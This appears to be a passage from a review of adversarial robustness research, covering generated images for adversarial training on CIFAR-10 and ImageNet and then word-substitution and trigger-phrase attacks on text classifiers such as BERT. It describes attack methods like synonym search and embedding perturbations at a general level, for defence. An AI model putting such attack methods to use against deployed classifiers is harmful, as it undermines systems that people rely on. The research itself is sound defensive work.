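The shorter running time depends on faster convergence, not just on having fewer pictures. In Wang and colleagues' training, each pass took the same time with 1 million generated pictures as with 50 million, because it always drew 50,000 examples. The saving may therefore be smaller for networks that keep improving over thousands of passes. The best CIFAR-10 network used 300 million distinct pictures, and under the scaling law every increase in that number helps. It is still unknown whether a well-chosen tenth would work as well at that scale.

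Ghosh and colleagues give priority to uncertain pictures, which is almost the opposite of what Wang and colleagues did. For their sets of a million, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million pictures and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest. A picture with a high score probably has the right label and shows its class clearly, but the network learns more from a picture near the boundary if its label is right. The better choice may therefore depend on how reliable the labels are. A direct test would apply both rules to the same pool of class-conditional pictures, whose labels don't come from a classifier.

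*Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025), which studies image classification more generally, also favours a targeted approach. It reports that generated images with a lower FID did not always improve performance, because images too similar to the real ones can amplify noise already in the data.

Researchers can also get more from the diffusion model without adding images. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to match the model's internal features as well as to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this lengthened training by only about 4%, because the repeated attack steps already take up most of the time. Computing the features once, while generating the images, could reduce the added time but would use more disk space.

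## Where the gain appears beyond small images, and where it does not

Most of the evidence so far comes from 32×32 images in ten or a hundred classes. ImageNet is a harder test, with about 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes. Networks usually process them at 224×224 pixels, which gives an attacker 150,528 numbers to change instead of 3,072. Generated data might matter less on ImageNet, because its training set is about 25 times the size of CIFAR-10's and the web has many similar photographs.

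### Four million generated images on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues used LightningDiT, a recent diffusion model, to generate 4 million images, about three for each original. They tested two moderate-sized networks. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network, like those in the CIFAR experiments. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches of 16×16 pixels and processes them much as a language model processes words. Both started from DINOv3 checkpoints, the weights of networks that had already learned general visual features without labels. They then trained both networks adversarially for 100 passes, with three attack steps per picture.

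At a budget of 4/255, the generated images raised ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34% and ViT-B/16's from 51.62% to 54.88%. Clean accuracy rose by 2.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. The robust accuracies varied by less than half a point across three repeated runs, so random variation between runs does not explain the improvement over the team's own baseline.

The baseline is low, though. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists a robust accuracy of 55.8% for an earlier ConvNeXt-B trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, and *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) gives 54.54% for what appears to be the same network. Both figures are higher than the 54.34% that Huang and colleagues got with 4 million extra images. The earlier network was trained on 384 million attacked images, equivalent to 300 passes over ImageNet, so some of the 5-point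 gain may disappear against a baseline trained for longer. For ViT-B/16, the score with generated images is still 1.4 points above the 53.5% of an earlier version trained on ImageNet alone.

The starting weights also matter more than the generated images. A ViT-B/16 trained from scratch reached only 48.06%, apparently with the same generated images, so starting from DINOv3 weights added almost 7 points. Huang and colleagues don't report a run from scratch without generated images, which would show how much the images help a network without pretraining.

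### Aligning the classifier with the diffusion model

Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers to match the diffusion model's features. These features should be fairly insensitive to small disturbances because the model learns to remove noise. The team tested this by training a linear classifier on the features of a frozen diffusion model. The classifier resisted very small attacks better than an ordinary network did, but needed adversarial training to resist larger ones.

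To match the features, the classifier processes the attacked version of each training picture, $\hat{x}$, while the frozen diffusion model processes the clean version with a little random noise added, $x_t$. An extra loss term rewards the classifier for producing similar features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRA}} = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g_{\text{proj}}(h^{\text{CLS}}_{\hat{x}}),\; h^{\text{DR}}_{x_t,t,y}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRA}}$$

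$h^{\text{CLS}}_{\hat{x}}$ is the classifier's list of features, and $h^{\text{DR}}_{x_t,t,y}$ is the diffusion model's list at noise level $t$ for a picture with label $y$. The two lists have different lengths and meanings, so a small three-layer network, $g_{\text{proj}}$, translates one into the other. The similarity measure, sim, is the cosine of the angle between the lists, treated as vectors, and equals 1 when they point the same way. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, and the team set the weight λ to 1.2.

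The classifier has to produce the features of the clean picture from the attacked one, so matching the features and resisting the attack become parts of one task. Once trained, the classifier needs neither the diffusion model nor the translating network. Alignment lengthened training on ImageNet by about 13%.

| Dataset (budget) | Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy without alignment | Robust accuracy with alignment |
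|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 34 layers | none | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 28 layers | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 28 layers | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 66.41% | 67.68% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 28 layers | 1 million | 35.72% | 36.27% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | ConvNeXt-B | none | 49.40% | 51.77% |
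| ImageNet (4/255) | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | ViT-B/16 | none | 51.62% | 52.95% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% |

Alignment helps in every row, but less when there are more generated images. This makes sense if the images and the features carry some of the same information. Clean accuracy rises too, by 4.6 points in the first row and about 2 points in the ImageNet rows. On CIFAR-10 with a million generated images, 400 passes with alignment gave slightly better results than 800 without it, so alignment can replace some training.

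Two further tests suggest that learning to generate pictures makes the features useful. When the team took the target features from a classifier that had the same network design as the diffusion model and was trained on noisy pictures, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% without alignment. On ImageNet they tried target features from two widely used networks and from DINOv3, which had been a good starting point for training. Training collapsed within a few passes every time, even with λ reduced to 0.1.

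### A billion real photographs

For ImageNet, researchers can also collect more photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues did so with a training method called AdvXL. Their largest dataset, DataComp-1B, contains about 1.3 billion pictures from the web, each with a caption instead of a class label. A frozen text network turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the image network learns to turn each picture into a list close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The attacker alters the picture to make it match a wrong caption.

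To limit computation, the team first trained on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with stronger ones. In a test on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, shrinking the images to 112×112 cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. The brief second stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%.

The largest network, with about a billion weights, was trained on 5.12 billion images in the first stage. On ImageNet, it reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best earlier network reached 59.6% robust accuracy, with a fifth as many weights and a twelfth of the computation. In 2026, the best of the 14 RobustBench networks listed in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* still scored only 58.92%.

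More data accounts for only part of the 11.4-point improvement, because the network was also larger and trained for longer. Wang, Li and colleagues separated some of these effects in smaller runs, measured with a 20-step PGD attack. Without any extra training, switching a ViT-L/16 from the usual ImageNet to ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images, raised robust accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%. Tripling the length of the first training stage then raised it to 58.3%. Larger networks also need more data to be worthwhile. ViT-H/14 beat ViT-L/16 by only 0.2 points when both trained on ImageNet alone, but by 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K.

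In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues then adversarially trained ΔCLIP, a general image-and-text model, on DataComp-1B. Such a model can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing each picture with the names of the classes. ΔCLIP's robust accuracy on this task was 60.0% at 4/255, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier robust model of this type, although that model was smaller and had been adversarially trained only on ImageNet. ΔCLIP's training set paired real pictures with captions, half of which were machine-written. Researchers have also begun to reuse the robust networks inside larger systems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests AdvXL networks as the visual component of a chatbot that answers questions about pictures.

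On this evidence, generated images can supplement real ones on ImageNet but have not been shown to replace them. The best result with generated images, 56.42%, is almost 15 points below AdvXL's, but AdvXL used a network more than ten times as large and hundreds of times as many distinct images. A fairer test would train the same network twice for the same time, once with extra generated images and once with an equal number of extra real ones, as Gowal and colleagues did approximately for CIFAR-10.

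Real photographs are probably still better than generated images where they are plentiful. A generator trained only on ImageNet learns from 1.28 million pictures, while a web collection adds objects, backgrounds and viewpoints that ImageNet lacks. The TinyImageNet experiments support this, since most of the benefit there came from a generator trained on a larger dataset. Generated images make more sense for tasks such as medical imaging, where extra real pictures are hard to get, though none of these ImageNet experiments tests such a task.

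### Generated data without adversarial training

In a workshop paper, *Adversarial Training with Synthesized Data*, Bayat and Rish (2024) found that synthesized data helped adversarial training considerably but did not help ordinary training. Adversarially trained networks also improved more gradually and made less overconfident predictions, which Bayat and Rish took as a sign that such networks rely less on easy features that an attacker can change.

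This result fits the theory, in which ordinary training needs far fewer examples and gains much less from machine-labelled ones. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) notes that other experiments on ordinary training have had mixed results. Azizi and colleagues improved ordinary ImageNet classification with pictures from Imagen, a text-to-image model trained on far more than ImageNet. Bansal and Grover found no advantage when the diffusion model was trained on ImageNet alone. So ordinary training can benefit from generated images, but perhaps only when the generator adds information from outside the classifier's training set. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 benefited without any such information.

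Those experiments concern clean accuracy. The ordinary classifier that Carmon and colleagues trained on extra real pictures failed completely under attack. So did OpenAI's original CLIP model, which was trained without attacks on a far larger collection of 400 million web pictures. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, CLIP classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and none under attack at 4/255.

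Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) report one apparent exception in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*. They froze a diffusion model, trained only a small classifier on its features, without adversarial examples, and reported up to 56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Their other results give reason to doubt that figure. The same classifier scored 39% under a 20-step PGD attack and 44% under a stronger version of PGD that is part of AutoAttack, and a score under all of AutoAttack should never be higher than the score under one of its parts.

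The likely cause is that the method adds random noise to each picture before classifying it, which makes the attack less effective. Huang and colleagues retested a similar classifier using an attack that averages over many draws of the noise, and its robust accuracy fell from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%. Diffusion features resist attacks somewhat better than ordinary ones, but they are no replacement for adversarial training.

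### Natural corruptions and certified robustness

Corruptions such as blur, noise, fog and heavy compression also change a picture, but nobody chooses them to fool a classifier. Researchers measure robustness to them as average accuracy on corrupted test pictures. The standard test sets add "-C" to the name of the original dataset, as in CIFAR-10-C. Training for this kind of robustness doesn't require simulating an attacker, and the usual method is to alter the training pictures at random.

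*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, published in 2025, suggests that the quantity of training data doesn't by itself determine robustness. It covers more than 30 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The ImageNet-C corruptions succeeded least often, 9.6% of the time, against a network trained without labels on 142 million images. Against the networks trained on about 22 billion, they succeeded between 16.7% and 37.5% of the time. The networks also differ in size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity.

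Generated pictures can help if the trainer alters them further. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined the million EDM pictures from the adversarial training experiments with style transfer, which repaints a picture in the style of another. For features $c$ of a training picture and $s$ of a painting, they computed

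$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

where μ is the mean of the features and σ is their standard deviation. The formula removes the training picture's own mean and spread and substitutes the painting's. A second network then turns the result back into a picture. The shape of a frog survives, but its skin may look like brushstrokes.

Siedel and colleagues reached accuracies of 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C, which they report as the best so far. These figures also depend on standard random alterations, such as colour changes and rotation, so they don't measure the effect of generated images alone.

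FID is also a poor predictor of how useful these repainted pictures are for training. Repainting every generated picture raised FID from 2.52 to 52.03 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, accuracy and robustness to corruption were best when the team repainted 40% to 50% of the generated pictures, although this raised FID from 3.32 to between 9.55 and 13.06. The team's explanation is that generated pictures have good shapes but slightly wrong textures, and that repainting stops the network from learning those textures. The team trained these networks without attacks, so it is still unknown whether repainting would help adversarial training.

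Sastry and colleagues used a diffusion model with less computation. Their method, DiffAug, adds a random amount of noise to a training picture and removes it in a single step, which leaves an altered copy. On the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.87% to 20.87% and a ViT-B/16's from 50.75% to 52.78%. The ResNet-50's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76.15% to 75.95%. Because DiffAug alters existing pictures, it needs no additional ones and is closer to standard data augmentation than to sampling new pictures.

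Certified robustness is a stricter standard than surviving AutoAttack, because it requires a proof that no permitted change alters the classifier's answer. A common method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class comes up with probability $p$ above one half, no change with an l-2 length below

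$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.32. Anything that makes the classifier more accurate on noisy copies increases $p$ and therefore the radius.

In one version of this method, a diffusion model first cleans each noisy copy in a single step. DiffAug trains the classifier on such denoised images, and Sastry and colleagues report that this improves certified accuracy. Because the images are copies of training pictures, the result does not show how much entirely new samples would add. However, Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often make classification much slower or resist actual attacks less well than adversarially trained networks do.

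### Attacks outside the threat model

Adversarial training prepares a network for one set of changes to an image, and generated images make it better at resisting that set, but an attacker may use a different set. Under an l-2 budget of 2, an attacker can move four pixel values across their full range. An l-1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of all changes, allows the same for 75 values. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) used both budgets to test networks trained only against l-infinity attacks at 4/255.

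On ImageNet, generated images had inconsistent effects on accuracy against l-2 attacks, which were not used in training. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, generated images raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy from 40.01% to 43.54% but lowered ViT-B/16's from 53.26% to 50.75%, even though both networks improved against the attack used in training. The 50.75% figure varied by about a point between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Adding feature alignment brought ConvNeXt-B to 47.64% and ViT-B/16 to 55.81%, making it more reliable against l-2 attacks than generated images alone.

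On CIFAR-10, generated images help against l-2 attacks up to a point. A 28-layer network trained against l-infinity attacks with 20 million generated images scored 70.25% at an l-2 budget of 0.5. The 70-layer network trained with 50 million scored 69.78%, although it was more than 3 points better against l-infinity attacks. When Wang, Pang and colleagues trained against l-2 attacks directly, they reached 84.86% at almost the same budget, an improvement of about 15 points and far more than additional generated images gave.

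AdvXL's largest network trained only on l-infinity attacks, but it transferred better to other attacks than the best earlier network of this kind. Its accuracy was 70.4% under the l-2 budget, compared with 56.2%, and 46.7% under the l-1 budget, compared with 33.8%. Wang, Li and colleagues credit the combined increase in data, network size and training time, but their tests do not separate the effects of the three for these attacks.

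## What changes when the input is text

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to a class, for example by marking a film review as positive or negative. Attackers can fool it by changing a few words, much as they fool an image classifier by changing pixels, so adding generated text to the training set seems worth trying. But the image result relies on a limit on how much the pixels can change, within which the true label usually stays the same. Text has no equivalent limit, because there is no word halfway between "good" and "great", and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

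### Threat models for text

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (Alsmadi, 2021) sorts text attacks by whether they change characters, words, whole sentences or a mixture of these. Character edits swap, drop or insert letters, and people can usually still understand the text. In *HotFlip* (2017), human participants' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% when the text was altered.

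Alsmadi considers character attacks easy to stop with a spelling checker, but homoglyphs, which are look-alike letters from other alphabets, have proved harder. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a competition to detect machine-written text. Although the teams had the code for the homoglyph attack, it was the hardest to defend against, with a score of 49.2%, followed by paraphrases at 60.6% and synonyms at 61.3%. Converting look-alike letters to a standard alphabet first should remove much of the homoglyph problem, but synonyms and paraphrases have no such simple fix.

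Synonym substitution comes closest to a pixel bound. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives each word $x_i$ of a text $x$ a list $S(x,i)$ of allowed words, including $x_i$ itself, and lets the attacker choose one from every list:

$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i)\ \text{for all } i\}$$

This set is finite but grows very quickly. Take a sentence of 20 words with 8 substitutes each, and let the attacker change at most three words. The number of versions, including the original, is

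$$1 + 20\cdot 8 + \binom{20}{2}8^2 + \binom{20}{3}8^3 = 1 + 160 + 12{,}160 + 583{,}680 = 596{,}001$$

Without the limit of three changes, the number of combinations is $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an average of $6^{108}$ combinations, or about $10^{84}$, for the film reviews in IMDB, a standard dataset.

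For some of the 596,001 versions, the original label is no longer correct. In one attack recorded in *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, the attacker replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which turned a negative review into a positive one. If one word in the sentence has one substitute that reverses the verdict like this, the attacker can combine it with up to two other changes, so $1 + 19\cdot 8 + \binom{19}{2}8^2 = 11{,}097$ versions contain it, about 1.9% of the total. This share is small, but the attacker searches for versions that change the classifier's answer, and a good classifier should change its answer on these. Its correct answer is then counted as an error, and adversarial training teaches the network the wrong label.

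The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. For TextFooler, a widely used synonym attack, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) reports that human labels for original and attacked texts agreed 92% of the time on short film reviews and 85% of the time on SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate logically. That test covered only 100 attacked texts from each dataset. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that people generally disagreed that the substituted words preserved the meaning. Both results can be right, because a text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label.

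Even people find it hard to change a text's words without changing its label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who tried to do this fooled a classifier about half the time, but only 58% of the texts that fooled it kept their original sentiment.

Attack designers therefore add filters to check that the altered text keeps its meaning and stays grammatical. These filters are approximate, and there is no agreed scale for combining them. In 2026, *LBA* still defined a good synonym attack by its similarity to the original, its fluency and the share of words changed.

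Paraphrase attacks rewrite whole sentences, so they can change almost every word and still keep the label. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018), five people labelled paraphrased texts about as accurately as the originals. An attacker can also add text without changing the original wording, as Jia and Liang did when they inserted distracting sentences into documents (cited in *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019). A limit on the number of changed words would rule out most paraphrases and doesn't apply naturally to added text.

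A classifier that resists every pixel change of up to 8/255 also resists every change of up to 4/255. Different kinds of text attack have no such ordering. In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022), adversarial training raised a sentiment classifier's accuracy under a synonym attack from 16.64% to 30.64%, but its accuracy under an attack that adds a trigger phrase stayed at about 5%.

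### Adversarial training on text

A text network first converts each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. These numbers vary continuously, so trainers can attack them as they would pixels. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, joined all the embeddings of a text into one long vector $s$ and added the perturbation

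$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s;\hat\theta)$$

Here $p(y \mid s;\hat\theta)$ is the probability that the network, with its current weights $\hat\theta$, assigns to the right label $y$. The gradient $g$ points towards greater confidence in that label, so the attack moves a distance ε in the opposite direction. Miyato and colleagues also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because otherwise the network could have made them so large that ε hardly mattered.

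A version of this method that needs no labels reduced the error rate on unattacked IMDB reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. But the shifted embeddings don't match any real word, and an attacker normally has no access to them, so Miyato and colleagues described the method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". Zhu and colleagues' method, FreeLB, is also meant to improve ordinary accuracy. It takes several attack steps and updates the weights with the average gradient across them. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, it raised the score of BERT, a widely used language model, from 78.3 to 79.4.

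Zhu and colleagues call their attacker strictly stronger than one who must write real text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no edit to the text could. This holds only if their attacker may move an embedding far enough to reach those of substitute words, and even then it can't add a sentence.

Adversarial training can instead search for real words to substitute into the text. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) designed a faster attack for this purpose, called A2T. It ranks the words of a text by the size of the loss gradient at each one, then replaces them one at a time with near-synonyms. It rejects replacements that change the part of speech or make the sentence too different from the original. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn to measure its importance.

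A2T takes six seconds per review, so it is still too slow to run at every training step. Yoo and Qi ran it once before each pass through the data, on 20% of the training texts, and found that attacking more of them did not reliably help. On IMDB, this training reduced A2T's success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 12.7% and TextFooler's from 85.0% to 66.0%.

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches using four word-substitution attacks. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. MR is a set of short film-review snippets.

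| Training of BERT | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Training time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 62.0% | 79 minutes |
| Word search (A2T) | 59.5% | 56.1% | 1,601 minutes |
| Word search (A2T with words from a language model) | 49.2% | 57.2% | 1,494 minutes |
| Word search (BERT-Attack) | 52.6% | 56.1% | 1,495 minutes |
| Embedding attack (PGD) | 66.2% | 60.5% | 158 minutes |
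| Embedding attack (TRADES-style loss) | 71.4% | 61.5% | 163 minutes |

Word search helped moderately and took about 20 times as long as ordinary training. Training on embedding attacks made the classifier less robust on IMDB, possibly because Altinisik and colleagues limited the perturbation to a length of 0.003. They mention earlier work in which FreeLB did better with no limit. In *DiffuseDef*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean a text's features at test time. They also tested an improved FreeLB, which raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler from 7.7% to 44.2%. Training on embedding attacks can therefore protect against word substitution, but the result depends heavily on the size of the perturbation.

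Dong and colleagues combined features of both approaches. Their method lets the attacker use any weighted average of the embeddings of a word's substitutes, such as 60% "movie" and 40% "picture" in place of "film". The trainer can then follow gradients within a region that includes every listed substitute. The method raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under a strong synonym attack from 38.1% to 74.8%. But accuracy on unattacked reviews was only 78.1%, compared with about 94% for the ordinary BERT in Yoo and Qi's tests.

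All these methods keep the length and structure of the text mostly fixed, so they do not directly prepare a classifier for paraphrases or added sentences. They can also make it less sensitive to changes in meaning. In *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022), training against synonym attacks cut their success rate on BERT from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of antonym attacks, which try to change the meaning without changing the classifier's prediction, rose from 56% to 63%. Human attackers make much larger edits, and *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) reports that training on word substitutions did not improve robustness to human attacks.

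### Labels and the distance between classes

To explain why generated images help, Gowal and colleagues assume that no two realistic images with different labels lie within the attacker's budget of each other. This is false for text when the budget is a limit on the number of changed words. "An amateurish production" and "an enthusiastic production" are both ordinary phrases with different labels, and they differ by one word. No classifier can label both correctly and also give the same label to every text within the budget of each, however much data it is trained on. Restricting substitutions to carefully chosen synonyms makes the assumption more plausible, but the human tests suggest that many attacks violate it.

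An accurate labeller is easier to find when the input is text. Yoo and Qi's ordinary BERT classifiers labelled 94.0% of IMDB reviews correctly, 90.3% of SNLI pairs and 85.4% of MR snippets. CIFAR-10 networks kept more than half of the gain from generated images even when the labeller was only 74.47% accurate. However, the BERT figures are for real text, and a classifier may make more mistakes on generated text.

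A developer can ask the generator for a text of a given class, as with class-conditional images, but the text it produces may not belong to that class. Sinha and colleagues found that including the label in the generator's input greatly reduced the number of wrong labels.

Text classifiers may tolerate label errors less well than image classifiers do. Image classifiers tolerate them partly because the second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use the label. Dong and colleagues used a loss of this kind for text. If the attack replaces "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", the second term penalises the network for changing its prediction, and a better labeller can't correct this because the penalty applies even when the original text is labelled correctly.

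The explanation for images also assumes that generated samples are rarely adversarial examples themselves. This is safe to assume for images, where query-only attacks need thousands of queries, but text attacks often need fewer. In Li and colleagues' tests on news and film reviews, attacks on an undefended BERT needed 348 to 540 queries on average. The human attackers in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* needed an average of 10.9.

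These attackers deliberately searched for samples that would fool a classifier, so the numbers don't measure how often an ordinary sample would. The condition probably holds for generated text that resembles ordinary examples, but text that imitates attacks is designed to violate it. Sinha and colleagues name wrong labels as the main difficulty in generating such text.

### Coverage and complementarity

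A language model writes by sampling each word from a list of probabilities. If none of these is zero, every possible text has some chance of appearing, and the coverage condition holds. In practice, no sample covers more than a tiny part of the sensible texts, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ sequences of 20 words. Developers also often exclude the least likely words to keep the text fluent, which breaks the condition even in theory.

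The variety of the actual sample matters more. Back-translation and SSMBA, two simple ways of making synthetic text, provide some evidence. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, and SSMBA hides some words and has a language model fill them in. Both produce altered copies of training texts, much as mixup does with pictures, so they would probably score poorly on Gowal and colleagues' measure of complementarity.

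Altinisik and colleagues found that back-translation lowered average attack success on IMDB from 63.8% to 41.6%, more than any of their adversarial training methods did. They attribute this to IMDB's long reviews, which leave more room for good and varied rewording. On the shorter MR texts, attack success fell only from 62.0% to 56.5%. Yoo and Qi found smaller gains on IMDB, and on MR they found that SSMBA made RoBERTa slightly more vulnerable to the A2T attack. Both teams measured how the trained classifiers performed but not how varied the synthetic text was, so length is only a plausible explanation.

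Researchers could apply the complementarity test to text by replacing Inception with a network that turns sentences into features. But the generator may have been trained on the test set. The IMDB reviews have been public since 2011, and a language model trained on web text may have memorised some of them. Generated reviews close to the test set could then be copies. The CIFAR-10 generators did not pose this risk because they were not trained on the test pictures.

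Resemblance to existing data may also be a poor guide to how useful generated text is for training. Sinha and colleagues studied generated text that imitates attacks and found that neither closer resemblance to past attacks nor fewer label errors predicted which generator would help most against later attacks. This may not apply to generated text that resembles ordinary examples.

### Whether text classifiers show a shortage of data

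For images, the clearest sign of a data shortage was robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues saw under both l-infinity and l-2 attacks. The closest match for text is in Miyato and colleagues' results on IMDB, where a model adversarially trained on the 25,000 labelled reviews eventually overfitted even in its resistance to embedding attacks. The version of the training that needs no labels also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and the model's loss under attack stayed low. This resembles the pattern for images, though the extra data was real text and the two versions also used different losses.

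Later results are less clear. In *Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022), accuracy under attack tended to rise slowly with each further pass through the data, the opposite of robust overfitting. In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, stopping after 20 passes instead of 100 slightly improved robustness against most attacks but slightly reduced it against trigger phrases. Dong and colleagues used early stopping and called overfitting a dominant phenomenon in adversarial training, but the work they cite for that claim is about images.

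Text researchers may also train too briefly to see the effect. Yoo and Qi trained for four passes, while the CIFAR-10 networks that Wang and colleagues trained without generated data peaked at around pass 90 of 400. The comparison is rough, because a pretrained text model needs fewer passes than a network that starts from random weights. But the CIFAR-10 networks also needed long runs to benefit fully from generated pictures, so a short text experiment could miss both the overfitting and the benefit of more data.

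### Pretrained classifiers and pretrained generators

Most of the CIFAR-10 experiments trained a network from scratch. Text classifiers usually start from a model such as BERT, which has already learned from a large body of general text. Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial training erases part of this knowledge, because attacked texts differ from the text the model learned from. The harder they trained for robustness, the further the weights moved from their starting values.

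Their remedy, RIFT, adds a loss term that rewards the classifier for keeping information present in the original model's features. Under the same synonym attack on IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy from 74.8% to 77.2% and RoBERTa's from 70.3% to 73.5%, without any new text. Pretraining may therefore already provide some of the benefit that CIFAR-10 networks got from generated images. The ImageNet results also suggest this, because starting from pretrained weights added more robustness than 4 million generated images did.

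Unlike the CIFAR-10 generators, a modern language model has been trained on a vast amount of other data, so the claim of "no extra data" no longer holds. If its reviews make a classifier more robust, it may be because they contain information missing from the original reviews. Most of the gain on TinyImageNet also came from outside information.

The claim would hold again if the language model were trained only on the labelled IMDB reviews. But the 25,000 reviews average 239 words each, or about 6 million words in total, which is very little for learning to write fluent English. As a partial precaution, Sinha and colleagues used a generator, based on the language model T5, that was no larger than the classifier and no better at the task. This makes it less likely that the classifier learned from a stronger model, but T5 had also been pretrained on outside text.

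Real unlabelled text is also plentiful for many tasks. Miyato and colleagues had 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews to go with 9,596 labelled snippets of film reviews. An ordinary classifier could label these reviews, which is how Carmon and colleagues labelled photographs from the web. Generated text is more likely to be worth the effort where real text is scarce or private.

### An experiment to match the image result

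A fair text version of the image experiment needs a task with extra real text. Elec, a set of Amazon reviews of electronic products that Miyato and colleagues used, has 24,792 labelled training reviews and 197,025 unlabelled ones. Researchers could adversarially train one classifier on the labelled reviews alone and others on those reviews plus 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 or 197,000 extra texts. At each size, the extra texts would be generated reviews written to resemble ordinary ones for one classifier and real unlabelled reviews for another.

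The same ordinary classifier would label both kinds of extra text. Every run would have the same number of weight updates, enough for any robust overfitting to appear. The share of original reviews in each batch would need separate tuning for each source of extra text, because a poor mixture could hide a real benefit.

The experiment should include two generators, one trained only on the labelled reviews and one pretrained on outside text and then adapted to them. If only the pretrained generator helps, the gain probably comes from outside information. Repeating the runs with a classifier that starts from random weights would show how much pretraining the classifier reduces the need for extra text. The experiment also needs runs without adversarial training, because back-translated text made classifiers more robust without it.

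The attacks must be adaptive, meaning that researchers design and run new ones against each finished classifier, with full knowledge of how it works. Reusing texts that fooled an earlier classifier can make the new one look more robust than it is. After A2T training, Yoo and Qi's BERT correctly classified 94% of the IMDB texts with which TextFooler had fooled the ordinary BERT, but new TextFooler attacks still succeeded 66% of the time. The 16 published attacks in the software framework *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) would make a reasonable starting set. As in AutoAttack, a text should count as correctly classified only if every attack fails. The tests should also include paraphrases and added sentences, even if the training uses only synonyms.

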